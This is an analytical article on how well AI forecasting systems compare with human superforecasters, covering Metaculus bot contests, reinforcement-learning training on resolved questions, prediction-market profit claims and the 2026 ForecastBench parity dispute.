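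Bot makers were often surprised by what didn't help. One came 20th in autumn with a simple design, then added many refinements without testing them and fell to about 63rd in spring. Another started with 13 roles for language models, including a proponent and an opponent, and found that two models with fixed weights were cheaper and easier to predict.

Metaculus's experiments were also disappointing. It tried different search services with the same model, and none was clearly best. It also used a program to optimise a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, rewarding forecasts that matched the Community Prediction. In the live autumn contest, the optimised prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, against 4.71 for the ordinary one. Prompts that told the model to reason in a "Bayesian" way did worse than others, though the sample was small.

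Adding bots to a team helps only up to a point. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of its spring entrants, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but larger teams got worse as they added weaker bots.

Basic reliability seems to have mattered at least as much. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source entrant in both contests, said the bot lost 80 points on one question because of a mix-up over units, and about 150 more because it missed ten questions.

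### Training on questions that have resolved

All the methods so far leave the language model itself unchanged. Mantic also tried training one to forecast. It started with gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download and modify, and used about 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. (Thinking Machines, which published the results, sells the training service that Mantic used.)

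Mantic trained its model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what brought higher rewards. For each question, Mantic's system first did the research and stored the results. The model then reasoned its way to a forecast eight times, and each attempt received a reward based on its Brier score. Training made the reasoning behind above-average attempts more likely and the reasoning behind the others less likely.

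On a single question, this can reward the wrong attempt. If eight attempts range from 10% to 40% and the event happens, the 40% attempt scores best, even if 10% was the better estimate. Over thousands of questions, the luck should mostly cancel out, and honest probabilities score best because the Brier score is proper. Mantic also tried the logarithmic score, but training was less stable, possibly because its penalties are heavier.

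Mantic tested the model on questions from Metaculus's spring 2025 contest, using a score on which always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This means the probability it typically gave to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to 69%.

The research still mattered more than the training. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, the model gained only 3 points from training and still did worse than the untrained model with them.

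The trained model was most useful when combined with other models. Mantic's best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini made similar predictions, so combining them helped little, while the predictions of Grok and the trained model tended to differ from theirs.

These results all come from an imperfect backtest. The training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the test period. The test questions were new to the model, but training may have given it hints about how events in those months turned out. Mantic also chose the best combination using the same questions it reported results on.

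Others have had some success with the method. Metaculus's review cites Foresight-32B, a small model that the company Lightning Rod trained on resolved questions. It had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions kept out of its training, while a much larger model that was only prompted scored 0.211. Apart from Mantic's, none of the trained models in the review matched the best general-purpose models of their time. Researchers outside the big laboratories can't freely retrain those general-purpose models, so nobody has shown how much the training would improve the strongest of them.

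Resolved questions are also useful for testing a scaffold. FutureSearch reports in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that it did most of the work on its bot using them. A leaky backtest exaggerates how good a system is, but it may still show which of two versions is better. Metaculus lists how well such comparisons work as an open question.

### From the Fall Cup to the spring survey

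In the Fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, Mantic finished fourth in a field of more than 500, up from eighth in the summer. It beat the Community Prediction and most of the professional forecasters who took part. It used ordinary models, before any of the special training. A simple Metaculus bot running Gemini 2.5 Pro came 23rd.

Simple bots also fell in the rankings of bot-only contests. Metaculus's best single-prompt bot came second of 96 in spring 2025, 14th of 134 in autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus takes this as a sign that scaffolds are improving, which is probably right. But it kept its own bots unchanged throughout the spring 2026 season, while other entrants could switch to newer models. Nine of the ten best-placed bot makers who answered the spring survey were using GPT-5.4, while Metaculus's best bot was still using GPT-5.1.

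The spring survey gave much less support to particular techniques than the autumn one had. These are the correlations with a bot's score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Capping forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |

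The samples differ, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. The spring figures cover 42 bots, with winners overrepresented because they had to fill in the survey to collect their prizes. Even a useful technique could show no correlation if many people implemented it badly, or if nearly all the good bots and most of the bad ones used it.

Metaculus tested 33 features. Four had p-values below 0.05, where one or two would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with the score, at 0.42. The correlation was 0.34 for checking similar questions and markets, and 0.33 for collecting text directly from web pages.

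## July 2026: what the essay claimed and how strong its evidence was

Alexander wrote his essay after the annual prediction market conference in June 2026, where founders of AI forecasting companies had told him about their profits. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander wrote that he believed "all of these people", and suggested that large profits were what we should expect to see when bots overtook humans. The rest of the essay is more cautious, and most of its better evidence isn't about profits.

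### A forecast about the common cold

FutureSearch let Alexander try its system so that he could write about it. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had just started Intercept, a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Alexander asked the system how likely the rate of colds in the US was to fall by half by 2040. Within two minutes it had read 16 websites and started three subagents, AI agents that each research part of a question. After five minutes it answered 7%, with 212 sources.

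The explanation listed several obstacles that would all have to be overcome. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine research has failed. Intercept expects to need five to seven years or more to bring anything to market, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use. Even then, people might not bother to use nasal sprays regularly against a mild illness, and air-cleaning equipment is expensive to install in existing buildings.

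The last reason on the list was that the US doesn't routinely track colds, so a halving would be hard to prove. That is a reason to doubt that anyone will ever settle the question, but it doesn't make a halving less likely. The 7% may therefore be low partly because the US lacks the data.

Alexander asked a second AI system, made by the start-up Preseen, the same question and got 8.8%. A human superforecaster told him 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. He called this agreement "not bad", but it doesn't show that any of the forecasts is right. The two systems probably read many of the same web pages, and human forecasters are not fully independent of AI either. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis.

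Readers who tried ordinary chatbots reported a wider range of answers in the essay's comments. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 gave 18%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave about 8%. Google's Gemini first gave one reader 15 to 25%, then 6% after the reader told it to estimate each step separately and consider base rates.

Breaking a question into steps can easily produce differences this large. Suppose five things must all happen, and each has a 60% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If each step has a 70% chance instead, the result is about 17%, roughly double. Few people could say with confidence whether a nasal spray has a 60% or a 70% chance of passing its trials.

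Even waiting until 2040 won't show who was right. If colds haven't halved by then, as everyone expects, the lowest forecast will get the best score, even if it was much too low. If 7% is exactly right, a forecaster who says 7% would beat one who says 18% by an average of about 5 points on Metaculus's head-to-head score. It would take around 110 independent questions of the same kind for that lead to exceed its margin of error.

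Readers can check right away whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. One reader asked FutureSearch's system for the chance of contact with extraterrestrials within the next month and got 1%. The same chance every month would add up to about 11% over a year. Readers suspected that the system rounds anything very unlikely up to 1%. Such rounding wouldn't affect the forecast about colds, but it would make the system a poor guide to rare disasters.

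The trial is good evidence that these systems are quick and cheap and can give sensible reasons, but almost no evidence that they are accurate. Alexander went on to look for larger comparisons.

### The trend in Metaculus's scores

The first was a graph from FutureEval, which plots base models' skill scores against their release dates. Metaculus arbitrarily sets GPT-4o's score to 0 and fits a trend to the models that set new records. In mid-June 2026, the top score on the leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* was 36, the figure Alexander gives for the Pros. The best AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 19.5.

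Alexander extended the trend to July 2026 and added nine months of progress for a good scaffold, using Metaculus's estimate from the autumn 2025 contest. He doesn't show the arithmetic, but with base models gaining 0.9 points a month it must have been roughly this:

base models in July 2026 ≈ 23

advantage of a good scaffold = 9 × 0.9 ≈ 8

best AI systems ≈ 23 + 8 = 31

time to reach the Pros = (36 − 31) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 5.6 months

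He therefore expected AI to draw level with the Pros in about six months, around the end of 2026.

The nine-month figure is based on a good scaffold adding 5 to 11 points, and the answer changes a lot from one end of that range to the other.

| Advantage of the scaffold | Best AI systems in July 2026 | Gap to the Pros | Months to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 28 | 8 | 9 |
| 8 points | 31 | 5 | 6 |
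| 11 points | 34 | 2 | 2 |

Alexander acknowledged that this estimate of how much scaffolds help was about nine months old. Several people in the field told him it was too low, and a few top human forecasters said they were no longer confident of beating the bots.

The starting point is also uncertain. In May, Metaculus extrapolated that base models would catch up with the Pros around June 2027. Subtracting nine months gives September 2026, at least three months earlier than Alexander's estimate from the same data.

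The method also assumes that progress will continue in a straight line. A commenter suggested that much of the past rise might be a one-time jump from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Finally, the method assumes that the Pros' score will stay at 36. This score is an average over all the questions that both humans and bots have answered since Metaculus began testing AI models, and Metaculus warns that it may change. If the Pros have been improving, perhaps with help from AI, the average understates how good they are now.

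The spring 2026 contest provided a direct test of the estimate, but Metaculus didn't publish the results until September. The bot team trailed the Pros by only 1.25 points. Extending Alexander's trend back to that contest gives a gap of 8 or 9 points, well outside the margin of error, so he seems to have underestimated the bots.

But the contest compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten Pros, while Alexander's estimate was for the best single AI system. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. By that measure, he was right that the best humans were still ahead. The bots probably gained more than the Pros from being grouped into a team, because the bots had worked separately while the Pros had already shared their views.

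His date for parity has held up fairly well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the bot team finished the next contest just 0.26 points behind. The date may have been too late for teams of bots, which could already have reached parity in the spring.

### The Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup

In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans finished first and second and Preseen's bot came third. The questions covered topics such as the elections in Nepal and whether the US would attack Iran. Alexander concluded that humans and AIs were "in a statistical dead heat".

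The result is consistent with a tie or a modest lead for either side. Robert de Neufville, the forecaster who wrote *Tetlock Among the Machines*, works with Preseen and so has a reason to promote its third-place finish, but he describes the Cups as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Having more entrants also improves a side's chances of taking the top places, and far more humans than bots took part.

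To check how much was luck, Alexander looked at the early standings of the summer Cup. Two humans (benshindel and MarcosO) and two bots (manticAI and laertes) from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Preseen's bot had dropped to 40th.

Four repeats out of ten is somewhat more than luck would produce. In spring, 54 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions. If a similar number did so in summer and the rankings were random, about two of the previous top ten would place there again on average. The Cup therefore probably measures skill to some extent, but two humans and two bots are too few to show which side has more of it.

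Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, which is hard to reconcile with bots and the best humans being evenly matched. At least three of the top ten in spring were bots, so if all ten had been equally likely to win, the chance of a bot winning would have been at least 30%. The forecasters must have thought either that the best humans still had an edge or that more strong humans than strong bots would compete. On 20 August, according to de Neufville, laertes was first with 661 points, benshindel was second with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places.

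The same users gave a 95% chance that a bot would win a Cup before 2030. That forecast doesn't require great confidence in AI progress, because there are three Cups a year and bots have about eleven chances to win. If their chance stayed at 15% per Cup and the results were independent, they would have an 83% chance of winning at least once. An average chance of 24% per Cup is enough to reach 95%. Repeated chances also raise the probability in Metaculus' *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030?*, a separate question about beating a team of Pros, which stands at 98%, because a single victory in any tournament would count.

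Alexander compares benshindel and MarcosO to John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who drilled by hand, beat a steam drill in a contest, and then died. But MarcosO wrote in the comments that "essentially all top forecasters already use LLMs" (large language models), so the Cup is closer to a contest between people who use AI and AI systems working alone. A narrow human win therefore doesn't show that people could keep up without AI.

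### Profits on Kalshi

Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000, which the essay rounds up to 100,000. The money would have had to double about every two weeks for seven months.

This sounds like proof of extraordinary foresight, but a small advantage can produce it if the bettor uses it often enough. Suppose Kalshi sells contracts at 50 cents on events that really have a 55% chance, and an AI stakes a tenth of its money on each one. It gains 10% when it wins and loses 10% when it doesn't. Ignoring fees, the average growth per bet on a logarithmic scale is

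0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005

and the number of bets it needs is about

ln(2,000,000 ÷ 35) ÷ 0.005 ≈ 2,200

That is around 70 bets a week. In this example, the AI's expected Brier score is 0.0025 better than the market's, a difference far too small to detect in a fifty-question tournament.

The real history must have been messier than the example, which ends with the AI staking $200,000 at a time. Alexander says a bettor can often put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, so the number of bets matters even more. A person might need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to decide what to bet, whereas an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week. Alexander thinks this speed and diligence explain much of the profit, and that seems right.

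It also explains why the founder couldn't do it again. When Alexander asked, the founder said that there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, that his AI had already taken it, and that other people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. This partly answers several readers' objection that anyone with a money-making AI would keep it secret instead of selling access, because selling forecasts may be the better business once the easy profits are gone.

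Survivorship bias is another problem. People whose bots lost everything don't usually tell essayists about it, so the public hears mostly from winners. Luck alone is still a poor explanation for this win, if it happened as described. With fair bets and no borrowing, no strategy has more than a 35 in 2,000,000 chance, or about one in 57,000, of turning $35 into $2 million. Tens of thousands of people would have to try before one such success became likely.

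The bigger problem is that Alexander offers no trading records, only the founder's word. Even complete records might not be good evidence of forecasting skill. A co-founder of FutureSearch wrote in the comments that Preseen had also worked on trading techniques such as market making, which means offering both to buy and to sell and earning the difference between the two prices. A good market maker can profit without forecasting better than everyone else.

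### The claims about finance

FutureSearch's claim to be beating the stock market was about a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets on rising shares against bets on falling ones so that its returns don't depend on the overall market. More public information exists about this claim than about the Kalshi profits, and much of it comes from the co-founder's comments, which were unusually frank for someone selling a product.

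The company published its stock picks in August 2025 and evaluated them in late May 2026. Publishing them in advance avoids the problems of backtesting, and the co-founder said the results looked great. But the 95% interval for their Sharpe ratio, which measures returns relative to how much they fluctuate, included a value of about zero. Over less than ten months, even a Sharpe ratio of 2, which would be excellent for a fund, is within the margin of error of zero.

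The record on prediction markets was weaker. Alexander had heard that FutureSearch was beating Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. A reader found on the company's website that the gains since February came from simulated trades, and that a real-money account, opened on 10 June, was losing. The co-founder replied that three months of trading results were not statistically significant and that it would take about three years of results to know. In another comment, he said the simulated Polymarket portfolio had just gone from "solidly winning to net negative". That week, the company's bot was leading Metaculus's summer contest for bots.

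The best public evidence for an AI advantage in finance was Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions. Preseen's bot had recently finished first. MarcosO, a human competitor, commented that it consistently beat him on questions with plenty of accessible data, such as the yield on ten-year US government bonds. He did better where past figures had varied more, for example on the income a company would receive from its stakes in other businesses. His account of where AI is strong is plausible, but it comes from one tournament, which another commenter said usually draws about sixty people.

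Alexander also hinted that trading firms might be adopting AI forecasters, noting that one, Jane Street, was building its own data centre. A commenter replied that such firms make most of their money from fast, simple models of price data and have little use for forecasts of events. Neither offered evidence about what the data centre was for.

### The verdict and the title

Alexander concluded that the best humans and the best bots were too close to tell apart. His guess was that the bots were "very slightly better in finance, and the humans very slightly better in everything else".

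The first half of that guess was weakly supported. It relied on Market Pulse, a stock portfolio whose success could have been luck, and profits that might have come from speed or trading skill. The second half had better support, because humans had taken the top two places in the Cup and the Metaculus trend still showed the Pros ahead. The spring contest later strengthened that support, at least for individual forecasters.

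This verdict is much more modest than the essay's opening, where Alexander describes huge profits as a sign that bots have finally beaten humans. Whether it justifies the title, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, depends on what "superforecaster" means. Tetlock's original superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters in his project. Third place among more than a thousand entrants would meet a similar standard, even allowing for luck and for the many people who answered only a few questions. But Alexander's evidence doesn't support the title if it means that AI has overtaken the best human forecasters.

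He also used "superforecaster" more loosely than Good Judgment does, calling the Metaculus Pros "top professional superforecasters". The only other superforecaster in his comparisons was the person who answered the question about colds. He didn't discuss ForecastBench, which does compare AI with superforecasters.

Alexander disclosed that FutureSearch had offered him the trial, seen a draft of the essay, and then added a feature for the kind of conditional question he discussed. His section on how to use the product begins "This part will sort of be an advertisement, sorry" and mentions $20 in free credits for new users. He also linked to Preseen's waiting list. The trial forecasts and the most striking claims about money came from these two companies, both of which he recommended. That doesn't make his reasoning wrong, but the evidence from Metaculus was more independent of them, and it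 pointed to a near-tie.

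## July and August 2026: the ForecastBench parity result and the dispute over it

The Forecasting Research Institute responded to the essay's title on 16 July, two weeks after the essay appeared, with new results from ForecastBench. The institute wrote that several AI systems had "likely" reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best of them, with a p-value of 0.41. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and a Google DeepMind entry had 0.14.

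These are one-sided p-values, which count only results in which the AI system falls behind. None of them rules out a real human lead, and the superforecasters were still in first place overall. Lightning Rod, in *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, gave their Brier Index on 6 July as 69.3. (The company enters its own models in the benchmark.)

AI systems had nevertheless gained a lot of ground on the superforecasters since the spring. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, by the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), reproduces the 20 April leaderboard, on which the superforecasters scored 70.9 and an earlier Cassi system 67.9. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues had extrapolated the trend and projected parity in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. The announcement came ten months before their central estimate.

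Superforecasters had also expected to stay ahead for longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey the institute published in February. The median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

The institute reported two other firsts for AI systems. Cassi's system and an anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. The institute considers market questions the better test in some ways because they often call for judgment about one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, which suits language models.

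The preliminary leaderboard ranks a system after about ten days, once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April. Some of the 17 may have fallen below as well. But luck is a much less likely explanation for 17 entries than for four, even though the top three all came from one company, Torchcast.

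The institute gave three reasonable caveats. The statistical comparison with the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time, the results could shift as more questions resolve, and the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the data fitted parity better than an AI lead.

### How the benchmark compares people and systems that answered different questions

ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks, half market questions and half dataset questions. AI teams have 24 hours to answer. They give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, which covers dates from a week to ten years away. Each market question comes with the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due.

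The superforecasters answered 200 such questions in July 2024, and they could see market prices too. Several AI models answered the same questions. Karger and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.096 for the superforecasters and 0.122 for the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference far too large to be due to chance. No later AI system has been directly compared with superforecasters in this way.

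To compare forecasters who answered different questions, the institute adjusts for difficulty. Murphy gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

A market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose one forecaster says 90% when the price is 95%, and another says 50% on a different question when the price is 40%. Both events happen. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.01, slightly worse than the market's 0.0025. The second's is 0.25, much better than the market's 0.36. The second forecaster therefore gets the better adjusted score, even though the first has the better Brier score.

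Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them, adjusting for each forecaster's general skill. In effect, this compares the superforecasters with new systems through a chain of older ones. If an old model trailed the superforecasters by 0.03 on shared questions in 2024, and a new model beat the old one by 0.03 on shared questions in 2025, the method puts the new model level with the superforecasters.

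The chain can go wrong if the old model gets worse at forecasting in the meantime, which is likely because its knowledge stops at its training cutoff. Its poor scores would make the newer questions look harder than they are, and the new model would get too much credit. The institute limits this problem by excluding models from the estimate once they are more than a year past their cutoff.

It also tested the whole method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking was known. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) reports that the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for a ranking by ordinary Brier scores. The adjustment is therefore much better than no adjustment, though the simulation could only include the problems its designers thought of.

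On market questions, the method measures everyone against the market price, so the comparison doesn't depend on the chain, as it does on dataset questions. But it is less precise because it rests on very few human forecasts. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved, and those 57 made up half of their overall score. In April, the 95% interval for their market score ran from 76.3 to 85.8, while the interval for their dataset score, which was based on 521 forecasts, ran from 62.6 to 65.2.

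The Brier Index has a minor flaw of its own. On a single question, it equals 100% minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecaster can maximize their expected score by rounding their forecast to 0% or 100%. This incentive to exaggerate almost disappears over hundreds of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the problem after a reader pointed it out, and said it did not affect the rankings.

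### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published a first reply, *Not So Fast*, on 24 July, and a reply by Warren Hatch followed in August. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But some of its objections are strong, and it had made most of them in April, when its forecasters were comfortably ahead.

Good Judgment's first complaint was that the human baseline was out of date. AI systems keep improving, while the human score comes from one exercise in July 2024. The baseline's age would matter if superforecasters had improved since then, as Bastani and colleagues had suggested they might by using AI, but neither of Good Judgment's replies gives evidence that they have. Even if they had, this would have little bearing on the narrower claim that AI has reached the level superforecasters showed in 2024.

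A more serious problem is that the superforecasters and the newer systems answered different questions. Hatch quotes the institute's confirmation that "there is no overlap" between the two sets. The institute adjusts for question difficulty to address this, but for market questions the adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market price doesn't depend on the kind of question.

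When Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by market price, the average entry did best relative to the market where the price was near 50%, which is where uncertainty is greatest. The effect was much weaker among the strongest entries. Correcting for it barely changed the superforecasters' average lead over the market price, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

The Cassi system that overtook the superforecasters is dated 10 May 2026, so by August ForecastBench could score it only on questions that had resolved within about three months. The superforecasters' questions had had two years to resolve. If AI systems do better over short periods than long ones, the comparison favors them, and an adjustment based on the market price might not reveal this.

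The best reply on this point comes from Metaculus's contests, which give bots and Pros the same questions. The latest ended in a near-tie, as Wilson reported in December. Hatch would answer that Pros are not Superforecasters. But in July Good Judgment itself cited the Pros' lead "by a large margin" as evidence for the human side. Metaculus had not yet published the spring results, in which that lead had shrunk to 1.25 points.

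Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone", whereas its method depends on teams that discuss questions and update their forecasts. This is only partly accurate, because the exercise included a group discussion stage that began about halfway through, according to Karger and colleagues. The human score was also a group median. A reader of Bastani and colleagues' 2025 post thought this was unfair to the AI models because it compared a group of people with a single model.

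The AI systems don't update their forecasts either. Each entrant submits one forecast per question in each round, so ForecastBench compares forecasts based on what was knowable at the same moment. A team that updated its forecasts would have later information, so a fair comparison would require AI systems that also updated theirs.

Still, the superforecasters could probably have done better with more than about eight people per question. Good Judgment says that even its most basic commissions use at least 16, along with red teams (people assigned to argue against the group's view) and more elaborate ways of combining forecasts. ForecastBench has shown that AI can match a modest panel of superforecasters, but not whether it can match the best panel someone could hire.

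The last objection to the design was that many market questions do little to test judgment. Good Judgment cited two that the institute had used: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It called them "dataset questions in market clothing" because a sports database can settle the first and a climate record the second.

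It had used the same phrase in April about some of the market questions. At the time, though, its forecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, and it called them the category closest to its clients' needs. Its emphasis changed after Cassi's system took the lead.

The objection holds regardless of who was ahead. By Dominus's count, half of the market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders consider them nearly settled. The adjustment stops forecasters from getting credit for easy questions, but it doesn't make those questions informative, because a brilliant forecaster and a mediocre one will usually give almost the same answer to a question priced at 2%.

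Dataset questions have a different weakness. Their templates and sources are public, so developers can tune systems to them, whereas the superforecasters first saw them in 2024. The institute planned to replace these questions in autumn 2026.

### The Federal Reserve test

Good Judgment's remaining objection was that AI systems might simply be copying market prices. GPT-4.5 had mostly done so in 2025 (its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them), and the institute didn't mention the issue in its July announcement. Good Judgment supported its suspicion with a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and Superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024.

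Good Judgment reported that the AI system did about as well as the market. According to the system's explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". For September 2025, it started from Polymarket prices and probabilities that a tool derived from futures prices. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong.

Superforecasters have a better record on these decisions. The *Financial Times* had earlier found them 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025, according to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. In September 2025, before the Fed cut rates, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90% for a time.

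That example is less impressive than it sounds. Moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by 0.006 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't, so the 100% forecast has the better expected score only if the true chance of a cut is above 96%. One cut isn't enough to tell whether the chance was that high.

The whole test was also small, since the Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year and had made only about fourteen since November 2024. It was a backtest, although the newspaper took precautions against leakage. The market is also hard to beat on interest rates because so many professionals trade on them. The test does show that one AI system relied heavily on market prices, and this was explicit in its explanations, but it was not among the top systems on ForecastBench.

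### What copying the price would score

A more direct way to investigate copying is to work out what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by submitting the market price unchanged. Dominus did this in August. On a market question, such a forecaster's Brier score is the same as the question's difficulty, so the first two terms of the adjusted score cancel and only the average difficulty remains. On 11 August that average was 0.076935, which gives a Brier Index of

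(1 − √0.076935) × 100 = 72.26

This is the score for copying the price on the day the forecasts were due. The price that ForecastBench supplies is ten days older and somewhat less accurate, with a Brier score about 0.0076 higher. Copying that one gives

(1 − √(0.076935 + 0.007594)) × 100 = 70.93

Dominus calls these scores copier lines. The table compares them with the two best entries.

| Forecast | Brier score relative to the due-date price | Brier Index on market questions |
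|---|---|---|
| Copy of the price supplied | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

Dominus says no participant could reach the upper line by copying, because none of them saw the due-date price. The instructions given to the superforecasters and AI systems did not include that price, but a system with web search could look up a newer price shortly before submitting its forecast. For such a system, 72.3 is the more suitable comparison.

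Cassi's score is well above both lines, so copying alone can't explain it. Its system uses the market price to check its own forecast, but the final forecasts were better than the price on the questions that had resolved. In April, even the best AI entry scored only 75.8 on market questions, less than the roughly 76.3 that copying the due-date price would have scored.

Those April figures also show why Brier Index values from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The average difficulty of the questions had risen by 37%, and because the formula adds that average to everyone's score, everyone's index fell. The superforecasters' lead over the market price did not change. Cassi's new system ranked above them because it was a better entry, not because their score fell. It first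 did so on 29 June, fifty days after the date in its name, which is how long ForecastBench makes new entries wait before listing them.

Most other AI systems would have done better by copying the price they were given. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than the supplied price. ForecastBench also runs its own simple models with and without the price. Without it, their median score was 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With it, the median rose to 68.1, but repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so on balance their own reasoning made the forecasts worse.

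Some of the better entries may be doing little more than copying the market price. One of the top thirty, an anonymous system called red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of that price on 67% of questions. This is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because half of the questions have prices near 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster will be close to the market.

Murphy's paper includes a smaller test that compared three leading AI systems with the market price on up to 200 shared market questions from autumn 2025. Cassi's system at the time had a Brier Index of 82.0, against 81.5 for the price. On the questions they had answered, xAI's Grok 4.20 was 1.9 points behind the price and Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B was 0.6 behind. Murphy's own system was 2.3 points ahead in a backtest. None of these differences was statistically significant.

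On dataset questions, by contrast, Grok beat a simple base rate by a significant 4.7 points. So the clearest evidence before 2026 that these systems added information of their own came from dataset questions, the type that suits them best.

### Why parity doesn't require beating the market

Dominus then tested all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions against the due-date price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

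The correction is necessary because some entries will beat the market price by luck. About 90 of the 527 scored well enough that their true accuracy might have equalled the market's. If all 90 were only equal to the market, an ordinary 95% test would still, on average, rate about two of them better. Two entries passed that test, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). In the institute's February survey, one superforecaster had predicted that "given enough evaluations", one system would eventually beat the benchmark by chance.

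Dominus argues that these two p-values need no correction because the institute and Good Judgment had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. That is right for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the beginning. It is less convincing for Cassi, whose system the institute named in July because it had already topped the same leaderboard, partly on the same questions. Luck may have helped it reach the top, and naming it before the analysis doesn't correct for that.

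None of this contradicts the institute's result, because the institute tested whether Cassi's system differed from the superforecasters, while Dominus tested whether either of them differed from the market. The superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173 on average, with a margin of error of about 0.017, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220, with a similar margin of error. Each lead is only slightly larger than its margin of error, so neither remains statistically significant after a correction for 527 tests.

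The gap between Cassi and the superforecasters is smaller still, at 0.0047. Because they answered different questions, the errors in both scores add to the uncertainty, and the margin of error for the gap is about 0.024, five times the gap itself. The data are consistent with Cassi being clearly better, the two being equal, or the superforecasters being clearly better. To measure a gap this small, both sides would need to answer more than 25 times as many questions.

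Cassi's first place on market questions is therefore very weak evidence that AI has overtaken superforecasters. The parity claim is also less impressive than it sounds for this half of the benchmark, because a system that only looked up the latest price would trail the superforecasters by 0.0173 and narrowly miss counting as "statistically indistinguishable" from them.

Dominus recommended that the institute draw the copier line on its leaderboard so readers could see at a glance how much each forecaster improves on the price. This would take almost no effort and prevent much confusion.

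### The new superforecaster round

In July the institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values instead of a yes or no. If the superforecasters and the best AI systems answered the same questions at the same time, they could be compared without the chain of older models, and the human forecasts would no longer be two years old.

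Another round would not settle the matter quickly, because 90 more market questions would still leave a wide margin of error and some would take years to resolve. Good Judgment warned that a round like the last one would "merely reset the clock". It wanted a contest in which decision-makers chose the questions, forecasters updated their answers, and the public could see all the forecasts as they were made. Hatch repeated an open invitation to the leading AI companies to hold such a contest, and said that none had responded.

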